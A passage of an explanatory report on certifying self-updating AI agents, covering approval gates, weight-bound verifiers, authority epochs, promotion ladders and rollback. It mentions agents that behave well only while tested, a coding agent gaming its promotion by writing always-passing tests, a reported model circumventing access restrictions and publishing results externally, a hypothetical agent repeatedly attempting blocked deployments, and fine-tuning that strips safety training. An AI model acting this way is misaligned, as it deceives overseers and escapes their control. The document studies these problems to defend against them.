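Once *m* reaches ln(1/δₙ)/*D*, the right-hand side is at least 1 and no longer restricts the gate. If δₙ shrinks like 1/*n*², ln(1/δₙ) grows like 2 ln *n*, so the number of trials only has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates for the gate to avoid the limit. Scrivens's extension to changing distributions doesn't rule this out, because it requires *D* to stay below a fixed maximum.

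More trials can give an adaptive gate a better trade-off curve. Scrivens answers a related objection by saying that such a gate can only choose a different point on the same curve, which is true if the gate always sees the same features. But his own experiments suggest that more evidence helps. Two gates that judged the robot from partial simulations accepted 17 and 54 unsafe updates. When they could run the full safety check, they accepted none, and still accepted 37 and 78 safe ones. A third gate did worse with the full check, so a gate must also use the evidence well. Scrivens objects that the successful gates were in effect running the full check on every update, which takes far more computation than a classifier. He instead proposes proving, with little computation, that any update within a certain distance of a verified version is safe.

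The theorem is therefore a serious objection to gates that use the same limited information every time, but it doesn't rule out repeated testing. For the coding agent, the main obstacle is the number of trials required. Under the 1/*k*² schedule, the gate would need about 29 million clean trials in the first year, compared with 5.3 million if it tested each version separately at 95% confidence. If the company combined each week's updates into one proposal, the gate would need about 490,000. But the agent would then improve only once a week and would have to learn from older data. Updates that are only just safe would also fail most of the time, since telling them apart from those just over the limit takes far more trials.

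More trials help only if unsafe updates behave differently from safe ones during the test. If an agent detects the test and behaves well until it ends, or if the harm occurs only in situations that the trials don't cover, *D* is zero. The gate then accepts safe and unsafe updates at the same rate, however many trials it runs.

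## Limiting how far an update can move the agent

Testing every update is expensive because each test covers only one version of the agent. If the coding agent's company could test one version and then prove that all nearby versions are safe too, it would only have to measure how far each update had moved the agent. An update is bounded if it stays inside a region where someone has shown that a stated property holds. Such a guarantee has to restrict the updates, because theoretical results show that no method works for every possible change.

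### What theory rules out

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no algorithm can determine whether a self-modifying system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. The argument relies on Rice's theorem of 1953. Under that theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way.

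The proof shows that such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes. Alan Turing had shown that no algorithm can solve it. Suppose a program that runs forever without answering counts as unsafe. For any program A, we can write a new program that runs A and then, if A finishes, behaves exactly like some safe program. The new program is safe if and only if A finishes, so we could use a perfect safety checker to determine whether any program finishes, which is impossible.

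Gumbau Mezquita describes self-modification as a rule that turns each program into another, and applies Rice's theorem to whether the rule leaves a program's safety unchanged. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe and meets some technical conditions, no algorithm can answer this question for every program. This part of the argument is sound.

The paper then concludes that the question stays undecidable even for programs already known to be safe, but this doesn't follow. In its example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the modification makes it answer only the input 0. This makes every safe program unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is never wrong about a safe program. The only hard part is finding out whether the program was safe before the modification, which a certificate is supposed to establish.

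The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it answers 0 to the input 0, and a modification makes it treat each input as it used to treat the next one. The modified program is then safe only if the old one answered 0 to the input 1, and finding that answer could take any computation. So no algorithm can predict the result of every self-modification, even when the original program is safe.

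However, Rice's theorem applies only to algorithms that must be right about every program. A gate can refuse every update that it can't prove safe, and its only mistakes will be rejecting some safe ones. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that the impossibility may not hold for a system that can change itself only in a few fixed ways, although such a system gives up some ability to improve.

*Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proves that an agent that redesigns itself keeps the standard guarantees of learning reliably from data if and only if the capacity of all the models it could become stays below a fixed limit. Capacity here means the largest number of examples that a family of models can fit no matter how someone labels them. Models with too much capacity can fit their training data perfectly, including the noise, and still fail on new cases.

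One proposed rule accepts an edit only if it meets two conditions. The edit must reduce the error on a validation set by at least 2ε + τ, where ε allows for sampling error and τ is the required real improvement. The new model must also belong to a family whose capacity the developer capped before seeing the validation data. With high probability, every accepted edit then reduces the true error by at least τ. If the true error starts at 10% and τ is one percentage point, the agent can make at most ten edits. In experiments, an agent under this rule reached a test loss of 0.350, compared with 0.409 for one that kept expanding.

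We can conclude little about the coding agent's safety from this theorem. The number of weights in its model is fixed, so its weight updates already satisfy the capacity condition, however far the weights move. The theorem also concerns prediction error, not harm, and an agent could learn very reliably that undeserved refunds earn good ratings. But like Rice's theorem, it allows guarantees about restricted updates, and here the restriction makes the guarantee possible.

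### The ball verifier

A network with *d* weights corresponds to a point in *d*-dimensional space, and an update moves the point. Scrivens, whose theorem on classifier gates appeared in the previous section, proposes certifying one point, θ₀, and accepting any other point close enough to it. His "ball verifier" checks whether all similar networks behave safely on the same inputs, whereas most tools for verifying neural networks check whether one network behaves safely on all similar inputs.

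It needs two numbers. The safety margin *m* is how far the certified system stays from danger, for example the smallest gap between a robot and an obstacle during its test runs. The Lipschitz constant *L* is the most that the robot's path can shift for each unit of change in the weights. The verifier accepts new weights θ if

‖θ − θ₀‖ < *r* = *m*/*L*,

where ‖θ − θ₀‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance. The path then shifts by at most

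*L* × ‖θ − θ₀‖ < *L* × (*m*/*L*) = *m*,

so the robot can't reach the obstacle. Because the verifier measures the distance from the certified weights and not from the previous version, small steps can't add up to a large one without anyone noticing.

Scrivens works this out for the 240-weight robot controller on which he had tested the classifier gates. Its margin is 0.326 and his value for *L* is 44.57, so

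*r* = 0.326/44.57 = 0.0073.

All 200 random sets of weights drawn from inside this ball were safe. The verifier also accepted all 500 small random updates, with no mistakes. Each check took about a hundredth of a millisecond, while the full safety simulation took 410 milliseconds.

The ball is very small, though. If an update changes all 240 weights equally, each can move by only 0.0073/√240, or about 0.0005. The classifier gates were tested on random updates about 30 times larger than those Scrivens gave the ball verifier. When he gave the verifier updates of that larger size, it accepted none. The classifiers' failures and the verifier's success therefore come from different tests, and the verifier succeeded partly because its updates were tiny.

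The guarantee also covers only the situations used to calculate the margin, in this case 100 fixed pairs of starting points and targets. A robot that starts somewhere else could still hit an obstacle.

### Chaining one ball to the next

A learner soon nears the edge of a region this small. Guided training inside a single ball took the learner 95% of the way to the edge and improved the robot's performance by 2.95%. To go further, Scrivens takes the best version found inside the ball, measures its margin and *L* again, and draws a new ball around it.

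Ten such stages improved the robot's performance by 10.4% on average and moved its weights 3.5 times as far as the first ball would have allowed. But in the run he reports in full, the margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050, and the radius shrank from 0.050 to 0.007. The training rewarded performance but not distance from the obstacles, so each stage reduced how far the next could move the weights.

A simulated robot arm did better, with its weights moving about 17 times the first radius while its margin grew from 2.88 to 5.61. Scrivens had defined a safe arm as one with an average reward of at least −20, so training for more reward increased the margin almost by definition, though he calls the result remarkable. When he added obstacles to the arm's workspace, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 over ten stages, and in one of five runs the verifier accepted six unsafe updates out of 400.

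Those mistakes should be impossible if the margin and *L* are right. But in these experiments Scrivens estimated *L* instead of proving it. For the robot with 240 weights, he changed the weights in 300 ways, took the largest effect per unit of change, and multiplied it by 2.5 to be safe. An untested change could still exceed this estimate. The 200 safe samples don't rule this out, since they are compatible with up to 1.5% of the ball being unsafe.

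### Larger networks

Scrivens also calculated provable values of *L* for networks of seven sizes. The table gives five of them. The last column is the provable radius divided by √*d*, which is how far each weight may move if all move equally.

| Weights | Radius from estimated *L* | Radius from proved *L* | Proved limit per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 0.063 | 0.0090 | 0.00098 |
| 240 | 0.026 | 0.0021 | 0.00014 |
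| 768 | 0.051 | 0.00085 | 0.000031 |
| 2,688 | 0.035 | 0.00017 | 0.0000033 |
| 17,408 | 0.024 | 0.00003 | 0.00000023 |

From the smallest network in the table to the largest, the estimated radius hardly changes, but the proved radius falls by a factor of 300 and the proved limit per weight by a factor of more than 4,000. The paper reports that the allowed size of an update falls only slightly faster than 1/√*d*, but that rate is based on the estimated radii. The proved limit per weight falls roughly as 1/*d*^1.6. Even the largest network in the table has less than a millionth as many weights as a typical large language model.

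For a language model, Scrivens relied only on estimates. He trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion weights, for 200 steps using low-rank adaptation, so only about 1.26 million added weights could change. The estimated *L* was 90.59 and the margin was 1.0, which gave a radius of 0.011, or about 0.00001 per trainable weight. Of the 200 steps, 158 stayed inside the current ball. The other 42 each required a new safety check, and the model passed them all. By the end of training, it had moved 234 times the radius.

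The check consisted of ten hostile prompts. When Scrivens repeated the run with 50 prompts covering five kinds of attack, the model failed 20 of 49 checks. The final model also failed on one of the 50 prompts. Either the ball had accepted an unsafe step or training had continued from a version that had already failed, and he doesn't say which. He concludes that the mechanism works with any safety check because the ball accepted about the same share of steps in both runs. But that share measures how much testing the method saves, not whether the accepted steps were safe.

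The margin is doubtful as well. The value of 1.0 appears to be the share of prompts that the model handled safely, not its distance from failure. In the larger test, a score of 0.98 already counted as unsafe, so the real distance was at most 0.02. For the coding agent, a proper margin would be the gap between its certified harm rate of 0.1% and the highest rate the company could tolerate. If that rate were 0.2%, the margin would be 0.001. Even if *L* were still 90.59, the radius would then be 0.000011, a thousandth of Qwen's.

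Chaining doesn't solve this, because each new ball requires another full test. If one update moved the coding agent as far as this run moved Qwen, the company would need 42 tests of 3,000 trials each, or 126,000 trials in total. Nobody would use the intermediate versions, so the company could test only the finished update, which would take 3,000 trials. The ball reduces testing only when several released versions fit inside it.

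### Locally invariant domains

A ball treats every weight alike, although some weights matter much more than others. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, instead look for a region that is wide in the directions that don't affect safety and narrow in those that do. They call it a locally invariant domain. Let φ be a score for which lower is better, such as an error rate, and let δ be the highest acceptable average. A connected region *T* that contains the current weights is a locally invariant domain if

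E[φ(θ′, *x*, *y*)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in *T*,

where the average is over inputs *x* and correct answers *y* from the original task. The current weights alone satisfy this, but they leave no room to learn, so the aim is to find the largest such region.

Searching through regions of every shape is impractical, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use boxes, which give each weight its own lower and upper limit. To find the worst result anywhere in a box, they pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input is 2, the output lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and the next layer starts from that range. At the end, they take the lowest possible score for the correct answer and the highest possible score for every other answer. If the correct answer still scores highest, every network in the box gets that example right. The calculation takes at most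 four times as much computation as running the network once.

They then enlarge the box while keeping its worst-case score within the limit. If α stands for all the upper and lower limits and |*T*(α)| for the size of the box, the quantity to maximise is

|*T*(α)| + λ × (δ − average worst-case φ).

The multiplier λ grows whenever the box breaks the limit, which increases the penalty on further expansion, and shrinks when the box is within the limit. This search requires a smooth version of accuracy, so the finished box is checked afterwards against the real accuracy requirement.

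When training produces weights outside the box, the method projects them onto it by moving each weight to its nearest permitted value. If a weight may lie between 0.40 and 0.45 and training produces 0.48, the method sets it to 0.45. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the weights, even if an attacker chose the data. This is an advantage over an approval gate, which has to recognise each bad update. But the guarantee applies only to the stated property, so an attacker could still cause any harm that φ doesn't measure.

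A model that learns several tasks needs a box for each, and its weights have to stay inside all the boxes. If one task allows a weight to lie between 0.40 and 0.45 and another between 0.43 and 0.50, only the range from 0.43 to 0.45 satisfies both. This shared range can only shrink as the model learns more tasks, and eventually the model may be unable to learn anything new. A developer that has kept some data from the old tasks can instead calculate a new box around the current weights.

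A box also depends on a limited number of test examples. For a score between 0 and 1, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which requires the measured worst-case average to be below

δ − √(ln(1/β)/(2*N*)),

where *N* is the number of examples and β is the accepted chance of error. With 1,000 examples and β at 5%, the correction is 3.9 percentage points. That may be acceptable for a classifier, but reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 1.5 million examples. For rare harms, the company should use the calculation behind its original certificate, which needs only 3,000 clean trials.

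In principle, if no version in the box could cause harm on any of 3,000 random tasks, one test would certify every version in the box, including all 33 of a week's updates. The company must choose the box without using those tasks, and if it picks among several boxes, it must divide its error allowance between them. Someone would also have to bound everything that any of these versions might write or do over a long task, which is the harder problem.

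### What the experiments show

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested small image classifiers that learned five pairs of handwritten digits, one pair at a time. In the hardest setting, the classifier had to recognise every digit it had seen so far without being told which pair it came from. Their method preserved the ability to recognise old digits about as well as established methods, and it also certified a minimum accuracy.

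However, protecting old knowledge could prevent new learning. In a follow-up test in the same setting, the basic box limited accuracy on the second pair to 20%. When the researchers used a sample of the second pair to decide which 82.5% of the weights to freeze, accuracy rose to 73%, with a standard deviation of up to 18 points between runs. Without such a sample, the best result was about 39%. The company would therefore need a good idea of what the coding agent was going to learn next.

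The largest box was also not the most useful, because as the search continued, it kept widening the limits on weights that hardly affected the output, while the weights needed for the next task stayed almost fixed. The researchers therefore saved several boxes from earlier in the search. The extra computing time was modest. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds instead of 16, including 13 seconds to find the box.

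The fine-tuning tests used models from OpenAI, Alibaba, Voyage AI and others that turn a passage of text into a list of numbers. The researchers left those models unchanged and trained only one layer on top to classify comments as hateful or not. They computed a box that preserved accuracy on the first dataset, then trained the layer on five others. The layer kept a useful guaranteed accuracy on the original data and usually lost a little accuracy on the new data. A similar test started with English reviews and added other languages.

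In these tests, the language models themselves never changed, and the trained layer only sorted text into two or three categories. The results therefore support a much narrower claim than that of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, who present them as the first evidence that such guarantees can work in real language-model systems. The comparison with an established method is also uneven, because the hate-speech tests compare several embedding models with a baseline that uses only one of them.

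The researchers acknowledge that their ranges become looser as networks get deeper and wider. In a deep network, the early layers may be almost frozen, so that only the layers near the output can change much. A company could still use the method on a small part of its system, such as a classifier that decides which requests need human review.

### Penalties and frozen parts

Developers already have simpler ways to keep an update small. Elastic weight consolidation, one of the methods in the digit tests, adds a penalty to the training objective of the form

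λ × Σ *Fᵢ*(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²,

where θᵢ⁰ is the old value of weight *i* and *Fᵢ* estimates how important that weight was to the old task. Another method, learning without forgetting, penalises changes in the model's outputs instead of its weights. When developers train language models by reward, they often subtract a similar penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model's outputs and the old one's.

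A strict enough limit on that divergence would guarantee that the rate of harm hadn't doubled. If the rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% on the same mix of tasks, the divergence between the new and old distributions of whole trajectories must be at least 0.00039, the same figure that made the doubling so slow to detect with CUSUM. To rule out a doubling this way, a company would have to keep the divergence below 0.00039. For a task of 50 actions, that allows an average of only about 0.000008 per action.

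A penalty doesn't enforce such a limit, because a large enough reward can outweigh it. Training also measures the divergence as an average over sampled tasks, so if database migrations are rare in the sample, the agent's handling of them could change a great deal with little penalty. These methods can still be useful, and an agent trained with one may be just as safe as an agent kept inside a box, but its company would have to test it again to find out.

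Freezing parts of the agent strictly limits which weights an update can change, but not how much the agent's behaviour can change. The trainable weights in the Qwen run were less than 0.02% of the model. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite earlier work that used low-rank adaptation to undo the safety training of a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model. A frozen base model, like the one in SEA, therefore makes an update easier to remove but doesn't make it harmless.

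Freezing weights is more valuable when combined with a proof. In one of Scrivens's small controllers, the safe radius was 37 times larger when only the weights that control its reaction speed could change. The box method was also applied to language-model systems only by limiting training to a single layer. If the company wants a provable bound, it should first decide which small part of the agent needs to learn.

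### New memories and tools

All of these bounds assume that the rest of the agent stays the same. When an agent saves a memory, its weights don't change, so ‖θ − θ₀‖ is zero and the ball verifier accepts the new version without further checks. Shao and colleagues' coding agent behaved much less safely with its memory than without it, but the verifier would treat the two versions as identical.

A memory reaches the model as part of its input. Some verification tools cover changes to inputs, but only small numerical ones, such as slightly brighter pixels, and there is no comparable way to measure how small a change to text is. "Run the tests before pushing" and "run the tests after pushing" differ by one word, but an agent that follows the second will push untested code.

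A new tool can change the effect of an action even when the model produces the same output, and neither a ball nor a box will detect the change. The authority ceiling can still block a forbidden effect because it limits effects instead of weights.

Wang and colleagues suggest a limit that does include these parts of the agent. They would cap the size of a document store or tool library, which they count as a form of capacity, along with the size of the model. They also warn that separate caps aren't enough, since a small change in one part can multiply the effect of a change in another. A cap on the number of memories might make an agent's learning more reliable, but it wouldn't stop a single bad memory. One generous refund was enough to mislead the customer-service agent.

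The company could make a bound on weights conditional on a hash of everything else, so that the bound lapses whenever the memory, tools or workflow change. This is sound, but the first saved note would end the bound, just as it would end a certificate tied to a full hash. Alternatively, the company could let the agent store only choices from a fixed list. Five yes-or-no settings have 32 combinations, and testing each combination 3,000 times would take 96,000 trials. The agent could then switch freely between combinations without a new test, but it couldn't record anything the company hadn't anticipated.

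## Lowering, restoring and raising authority

Retests, drift alarms and approval gates produce evidence about an agent but don't change what it may do. Somebody has to decide in advance how each result should affect the agent's permissions. Shajari's Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization is a detailed proposal for automating this step. The system recalculates an agent's permissions when the grounds for them change, and can lower them, restore them, or raise them up to a fixed ceiling.

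### From evidence to permissions

The calculation starts when something changes in the agent or its surroundings, such as its model, its memory or the market it trades in. The system checks which pieces of evidence are still valid and applicable, and works out which claims they support, for example that the model is reliable enough to trade. It then applies a policy, written by the people responsible for the agent, that turns supported claims into permissions. In symbols,

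*A*ₜ = *F*(*B*, *X*ₜ, *E*ₜ, *C*ₜ, policy),

where *B* is the authority ceiling, *X*ₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings, *E*ₜ is the usable evidence and *C*ₜ is the set of supported claims. The result, *A*ₜ, is the agent's effective authority, which can never exceed *B*. It corresponds to the active authority in Zhang and Zhang's model.

An agent's effective authority covers which actions it may take, and can also limit how much it may spend, which accounts it may use, whether a person must approve each action, and whether it works on a live or simulated system. When a claim loses its support, the agent may therefore lose only part of its authority. For example, a trading agent might lose permission to place live orders but keep permission to analyse shares and recommend trades.

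Some rules apply regardless of the evidence. For example, if an exchange halts trading, the policy can immediately withdraw the agent's permission to place orders, however well the agent did in its tests.

### Limiting what must be rechecked

Rechecking every permission after every change would waste a great deal of work. Shajari's system therefore keeps a dependency graph, which links each permission to the things it depends on. One path through the graph might be

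model *M*₁ → evaluation of *M*₁ → claim that the model is reliable → permission to trade live.

If the company replaces *M*₁, the system follows this path and rechecks the evaluation, the claim and the permission. It does not recheck other paths, such as one that starts from an assumption about market volatility. A link means only that a change might matter. The old evaluation may no longer apply, but if another one still supports the same claim, the agent's authority stays the same.

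The graph saves less work when an agent learns through its weights, because almost every claim about its behaviour depends on them. People also have to declare the links, and Shajari's method can't discover any they miss. They probably would miss some, since updates often have side effects in unexpected areas. If nobody observes a change, the old permissions remain in force.

### Authority after a learning event

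When an agent learns something, this system recalculates its authority from the evidence that still applies. Learning alone doesn't raise or lower it. In Shajari's example, a trading agent revises its memory and its routine for placing orders, which turns version 17 of its harness into version 18. The evaluation of version 17 is still authentic, but it doesn't describe version 18. The company can respond in three ways, or combine them.

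Fail-closed requalification restricts the agent to a sandbox, to making recommendations, or to acting only with approval until new evidence arrives. This is the safest choice, but it works poorly for an agent that learns quickly. With 50 copies of the coding agent running at once, 3,000 trials take five hours, so the agent would regain its permissions just as the next update arrived.

Under selective continuity, an agent keeps only the permissions whose supporting evidence still applies. The coding agent could keep running tests after a weight update, because the sandbox limits their effects regardless of the weights. It would lose permission to push code, because the evidence for that permission depends on the agent's behavior, which the update may have changed.

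Under evidence-scoped continuity, an agent keeps its old permissions after an update if the original evidence explicitly covered the new version. A proof that every set of weights in a certain region is safe would qualify. A policy of accepting one test for the next ten updates would also qualify, but it is a judgement about risk, because nobody can measure precisely how much ten updates have changed the agent.

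Shajari also suggests quarantining each new version until the system has calculated its authority, so that the new version can't act on approvals meant for its predecessor. If an update passes an approval gate and takes effect, this calculation determines what the updated agent may do.

### Authority epochs

A reduction in authority can come too late to stop actions that the system has already approved. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent whose order is waiting in a queue when new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit. If the worker program that sends orders to the broker treats everything in the queue as approved, it will place an order that the agent no longer has the authority to make.

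The system prevents this by numbering each state of the agent's authority. The number, called an authority epoch, goes up by one whenever effective authority changes in any direction, and otherwise stays the same. Each approval carries the epoch in which the system gave it. In the example, the order carries epoch 41, and the lower limit starts epoch 42. The worker compares the two numbers and rejects the order because they differ. The agent may ask again, but the new request must pass every check under epoch 42.

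This rule is simple to enforce but imprecise. One number, the epoch, covers all of an agent's authority, so lowering a trading limit also cancels approvals for unrelated actions. The rule also misses cases in which an approval should no longer stand but the agent's general authority stays the same. Suppose an agent may place orders of up to $10,000, and a compliance officer approves one for $8,000 and then changes their mind. The epoch doesn't change, so the approval remains valid. Shajari proposes a second counter for such cases but has not built it.

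If the worker compares epochs and then contacts an outside broker, the agent's authority could change between the two steps. Only a system that compares epochs and carries out the action in a single step closes this gap completely, and most outside services don't offer that.

### What the trading tests showed

Shajari built a prototype on an open-source trading program and ran it through six scenarios.

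| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent requests an options trade and a type of trade nobody had authorised | The system refuses both, but lets an order for a permitted share through |
| A different model replaces the one that was evaluated | The agent's authority shrinks |
| The market enters conditions the evaluation didn't cover | The order limit falls from $10,000 to $1,000, and the agent may only propose simulated trades |
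| The market changes in the same way under a more tolerant policy | The limit is $5,000, and the agent keeps trading live |
| Someone changes the colour theme of the dashboard | Nothing changes |
| The agent presents an approval from before its authority shrank | The system rejects it before contacting the broker |

In the third scenario, the agent, its tools and its credentials stayed the same. When the market returned to normal, the old evaluation applied again. The system then restored the agent's authority under epoch 3 rather than epoch 1, so approvals from before the disruption remained void.

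The two policies produced different results from the same evidence. In both cases, the claim that the agent could trade safely on its own was no longer supported, but the tolerant policy still let it continue. The system makes such decisions explicit and repeatable, but it does not prevent a reckless policy from granting too much authority.

These tests show that the program follows its own rules in one domain, with a simulated broker. Shajari wrote both the system and the scenarios, and has patent applications pending on related ideas. The tests fed each change directly to the program, so they don't show whether a real deployment would detect it in time. The order that expires in a queue was only an illustration, since the test gave the old approval directly to the checking program. No scenario included an agent that learns, and none raised an agent's authority above its starting level.

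The recalculation took less than four microseconds in a separate benchmark, which used a preliminary security profile instead of the trading one. For a learning agent, producing the evidence takes almost all the time.

### Earning authority through performance

A company that has just deployed an agent knows little about how it will behave in real work. It can give the agent a little authority at first and add more as the agent builds a good record, much as it would with a new employee. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* applies this idea through four levels, from Intern to Principal. According to the Alliance's *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions*, an agent starts with read-only access. To move up, it must pass checks on its performance, security, business value and incident record, and someone responsible for governance must approve the change. Any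 significant incident demotes it automatically.

The argument is strongest for work that is easy to undo. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes giving agents standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks based on a reputation score, a safety certificate or membership of an organisation. In areas such as healthcare, it would tie permissions to the current risk. People already adjust their trust in this way. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports that users became significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent made a mistake.

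An agent's record is an unreliable basis for raising its authority because the agent helps produce that record. Suppose the coding agent can at first only edit files and run tests, and gains permission to push after 200 successful test runs. It can reach that number by writing tests that always pass. An agent influenced by an attacker might do this deliberately, and one that learns from rewards might discover it by accident, as Composer did with broken tool calls.

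Zhang and Zhang give a method for calculating which permissions such an agent could eventually hold. It starts with the agent's current permissions and adds every permission, up to the ceiling, that the agent could unlock with evidence it could produce using them, however it chose to behave. The method repeats this step with the larger set until there is nothing new to add. They call the result the escalation closure. For the coding agent, the closure includes pushing, so from the first day the company can guarantee no tighter limit than the full ceiling, even though pushing is still switched off.

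Now suppose pushing also requires a clean result from an evaluator the agent can't influence. Until that result arrives, the closure includes only editing and testing, so the company can claim a tighter guarantee. A fresh human signature would have the same effect if the signer looks at more than the agent's own records. A waiting period is also outside the agent's control, but it only delays the permission and provides no evidence that the agent deserves it.

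Zhang and Zhang therefore allow performance to raise or lower an agent's authority beneath a fixed ceiling, since the issuer has already accepted everything up to that ceiling. A company can then use rough signals, such as test results and error rates, to withhold authority from an agent that would probably mishandle it. The Alliance's ladder fits this approach if its top level has a limit that no record of performance can remove.

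An agent usually keeps any permission it has earned, so over time the agent's authority rises to its ceiling. Zhang and Zhang suggest withdrawing any permission that the agent hasn't used for a set number of steps. This reduces everyday exposure but not the worst case, because the agent can earn the permission back the same way. Shajari's requirement that evidence still apply helps more with a learning agent, since an old record stops counting once the agent has changed enough.

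Shajari adds conditions for promotion. They apply to any change that would allow even one new kind of request, but not to a change that only reduces authority. An agent doesn't earn the right to trade by doing good analysis, and good simulated trading is only partial evidence about live trading, where the agent's own orders can move prices. An agent might earn permission to trade small amounts of a few stocks while remaining barred from borrowing, which is hard to represent on a ladder that gives each agent a single level.

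The company should also limit how often an agent can try for promotion, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck, as at an approval gate. An agent whose harm rate is just above the certificate's limit, if allowed a new attempt every ten days, would have about an 84% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without harm in at least one attempt over a year.

### Contraction, suspension and rollback

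When new evidence makes an agent seem less trustworthy, the company can remove some of its permissions, stop it altogether or return it to an earlier version.

| Response | Best used when | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction | The company knows which permissions are in doubt | The fault may lie elsewhere |
| Suspension | The cause is unknown or the harm could be severe | Useful work stops, perhaps halfway through a job |
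| Rollback | An update caused the problem and an earlier certificate still applies | The agent loses everything it has learned since |

Suspending an agent can also cause damage. An agent that stops partway through a database migration may leave records split between two structures, so the company needs a safe stopping point or a person ready to finish the job.

Rollback helps only if a change in the agent caused the problem. In Shajari's test, the market became unfamiliar, and an earlier version of the trading agent would have been no better prepared for it. The company also has to restore the whole agent, because combining Monday's weights with Friday's memory, for example, creates a version that nobody has tested. If the earlier version has the same permissions as the later one, the epoch doesn't change, so actions the faulty version queued could still go ahead, and the company should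 cancel them separately.

No response reverses what the agent has already done outside its own system. Shajari points out that reducing the agent's authority can't prevent a trade once a broker has accepted the order. The company can sometimes compensate, for example by selling the shares, but it may lose money. It can't make a password secret again after the agent has published it. For actions like these, a check beforehand is much more useful than a fast response afterwards.

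False alarms are a problem too. One setting of the drift detector described earlier would raise a false alarm every 1,000 tasks, or about 110 times a year for the coding agent. If each led to a suspension and a five-hour retest, the agent would be out of use for about 23 days a year. An attacker could cause more suspensions by producing signs of trouble, which Shajari calls an authority-denial attack.

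A company can work out roughly when a full suspension is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is genuine, *H* the harm that a suspension would then prevent, and *C* the cost of suspending the agent needlessly. Suspension is worth it if

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

If the agent goes wrong about once a year, only one alarm in 111 is genuine, so the harm has to be more than 110 times as bad as the interruption. A threat to a customer database would easily meet that test, but a run of badly formatted commits wouldn't. For weaker alarms, the company could ask for human approval of certain actions while it looks for a second sign of trouble.

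Shajari also recommends making authority harder to regain than to keep, so that an agent near the threshold doesn't repeatedly lose and regain it. This rule should never delay a reduction after a confirmed and serious failure.

### OpenAI's pause of a long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company withdrew and restored access to a model designed to work unattended for very long periods. During limited use by some of OpenAI's own staff, the model sometimes worked around restrictions on what it could reach, and in one case it published results outside the company. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed this behaviour, and the company paused access.

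It then built new tests from these failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, because it had found that models got worse at this as a task went on. A new monitor reviewed the whole course of a task instead of single actions, since a series of acceptable steps can add up to something nobody would approve. The monitor could pause a session and alert the user, who could let the model continue if the alarm was false. This way, a false alarm interrupts one task instead of every user's work. But the user wants the task finished, and may dismiss the warning too readily.

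Before restoring access, OpenAI tested the model again in a small set of the situations where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of its unwanted actions than before, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. It then restored limited internal access and kept monitoring the model. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention. The safeguards were deliberately strict at first, and the company has since adjusted them to interrupt users less often.

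The order of these steps was sensible, but the evidence for restoring access was modest. OpenAI doesn't report how many situations it replayed or how many actions the safeguards missed. The replays came from known failures, so they provide little evidence about new ones. The model also doesn't behave the same way each time, so a clean replay could be partly luck. Given this evidence, restoring only limited access was reasonable.

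The case also shows the limits of undoing an action. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results the model had published, but other people had already seen them. Six later record-setting entries in a public contest cite them, including one by another company's model.

### The coding agent from alarm to restoration

Suppose the coding agent passes its 3,000 trials early on a Monday, and the result is valid for the agent's next ten updates under the company's policy. All the permissions in its grant are active, and its authority is in epoch 7.

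The agent receives its eighth update at 4 p.m. on Tuesday. In the next two hours it tries to deploy code six times, though it normally tries about once a week. The deployment server rejects every attempt, and the drift detector raises an alarm. Under the policy, after this many blocked attempts, Monday's result no longer supports permission to push, so the monitor removes that permission and starts epoch 8. Two pushes approved under epoch 7 are still in the queue, and the server that receives them rejects them.

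The agent can still edit files in its own working copy, where a programmer can review or discard the changes. The company also pauses the agent's learning so that the version under investigation does not change. If one of the deployment attempts had succeeded, the company would have suspended the agent completely.

Reviewers then read everything the agent has pushed since Monday and find a database password in one test report. They delete the branch, but somebody may already have copied it, so they also change the password.

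The cause, found in the logs, is a note the agent saved on Monday afternoon that recommended using the release script whenever a test hangs. Earlier versions ignored the note, but the version produced by the eighth update follows it. Testing the new weights without the agent's memory would have missed the problem.

The company could go back to Monday's weights, memory, tools and workflow. The certificate for that version still applies, so the agent could push again that evening, but it would lose eight updates. Instead, the company deletes the note and keeps the new weights. Nobody has tested this combination, so evaluators run another 3,000 trials overnight on 50 copies of the agent, including some in which tests hang. They find no harmful action.

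On Wednesday morning an evaluator signs the new certificate, and the monitor restores permission to push under epoch 9. A programmer looks at the two rejected pushes, which don't go ahead automatically, and asks the agent to resubmit one. Learning resumes, and the count of ten updates starts from the version that just passed.

The agent now has all the authority its grant allows. If the company later issues a new grant for deployment, it could begin with a copy of the service that no customers use and require a programmer to approve each release.

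## What the law requires when an approved system changes

The company in the coding example wrote its own rules for retesting its agent, but for medical devices, recruitment software and some other products, the law sets the rules. Where these laws allow for systems that keep learning, they usually let the developer get a range of changes approved in advance. The developer describes the changes it expects and how it will keep them safe, and a regulator or other assessor reviews this plan together with the first version of the system. Later changes that follow the plan need no new approval.

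### Change control plans for medical devices

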